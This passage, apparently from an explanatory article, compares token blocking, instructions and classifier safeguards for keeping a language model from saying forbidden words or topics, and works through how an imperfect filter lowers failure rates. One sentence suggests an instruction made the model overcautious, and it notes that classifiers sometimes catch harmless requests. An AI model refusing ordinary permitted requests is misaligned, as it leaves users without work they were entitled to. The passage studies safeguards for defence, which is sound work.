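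The filter didn't make the descriptions worse either. People guessed the right word from 38% of the descriptions written with blocking and 23% of those written under an instruction, although only eight people took part. The instruction may have made the model overcautious. But blocking in advance could remove too many words. On one card, the forbidden phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the", so the filter removed 2,171 tokens from the vocabulary.

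A list of words can't catch a topic that the model describes in other words. A developer needs a classifier that reads the request or the reply to do that, and the classifier will also make mistakes. Anthropic uses such a safeguard for Claude Fable 5, sending queries on some topics, including parts of cybersecurity, to a different model. The company says this happens in under 5% of sessions on average and that the safeguard sometimes catches harmless requests.

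An imperfect filter can still help. If it caught 95% of the failures in the earlier example, the rate per answer would fall from 5.4% to 0.27%, and the chance of at least one failure in 20 independent answers would fall from 67% to about 5%. The filter would catch fewer failures if it tended to miss the same indirect mentions that the model lets through.
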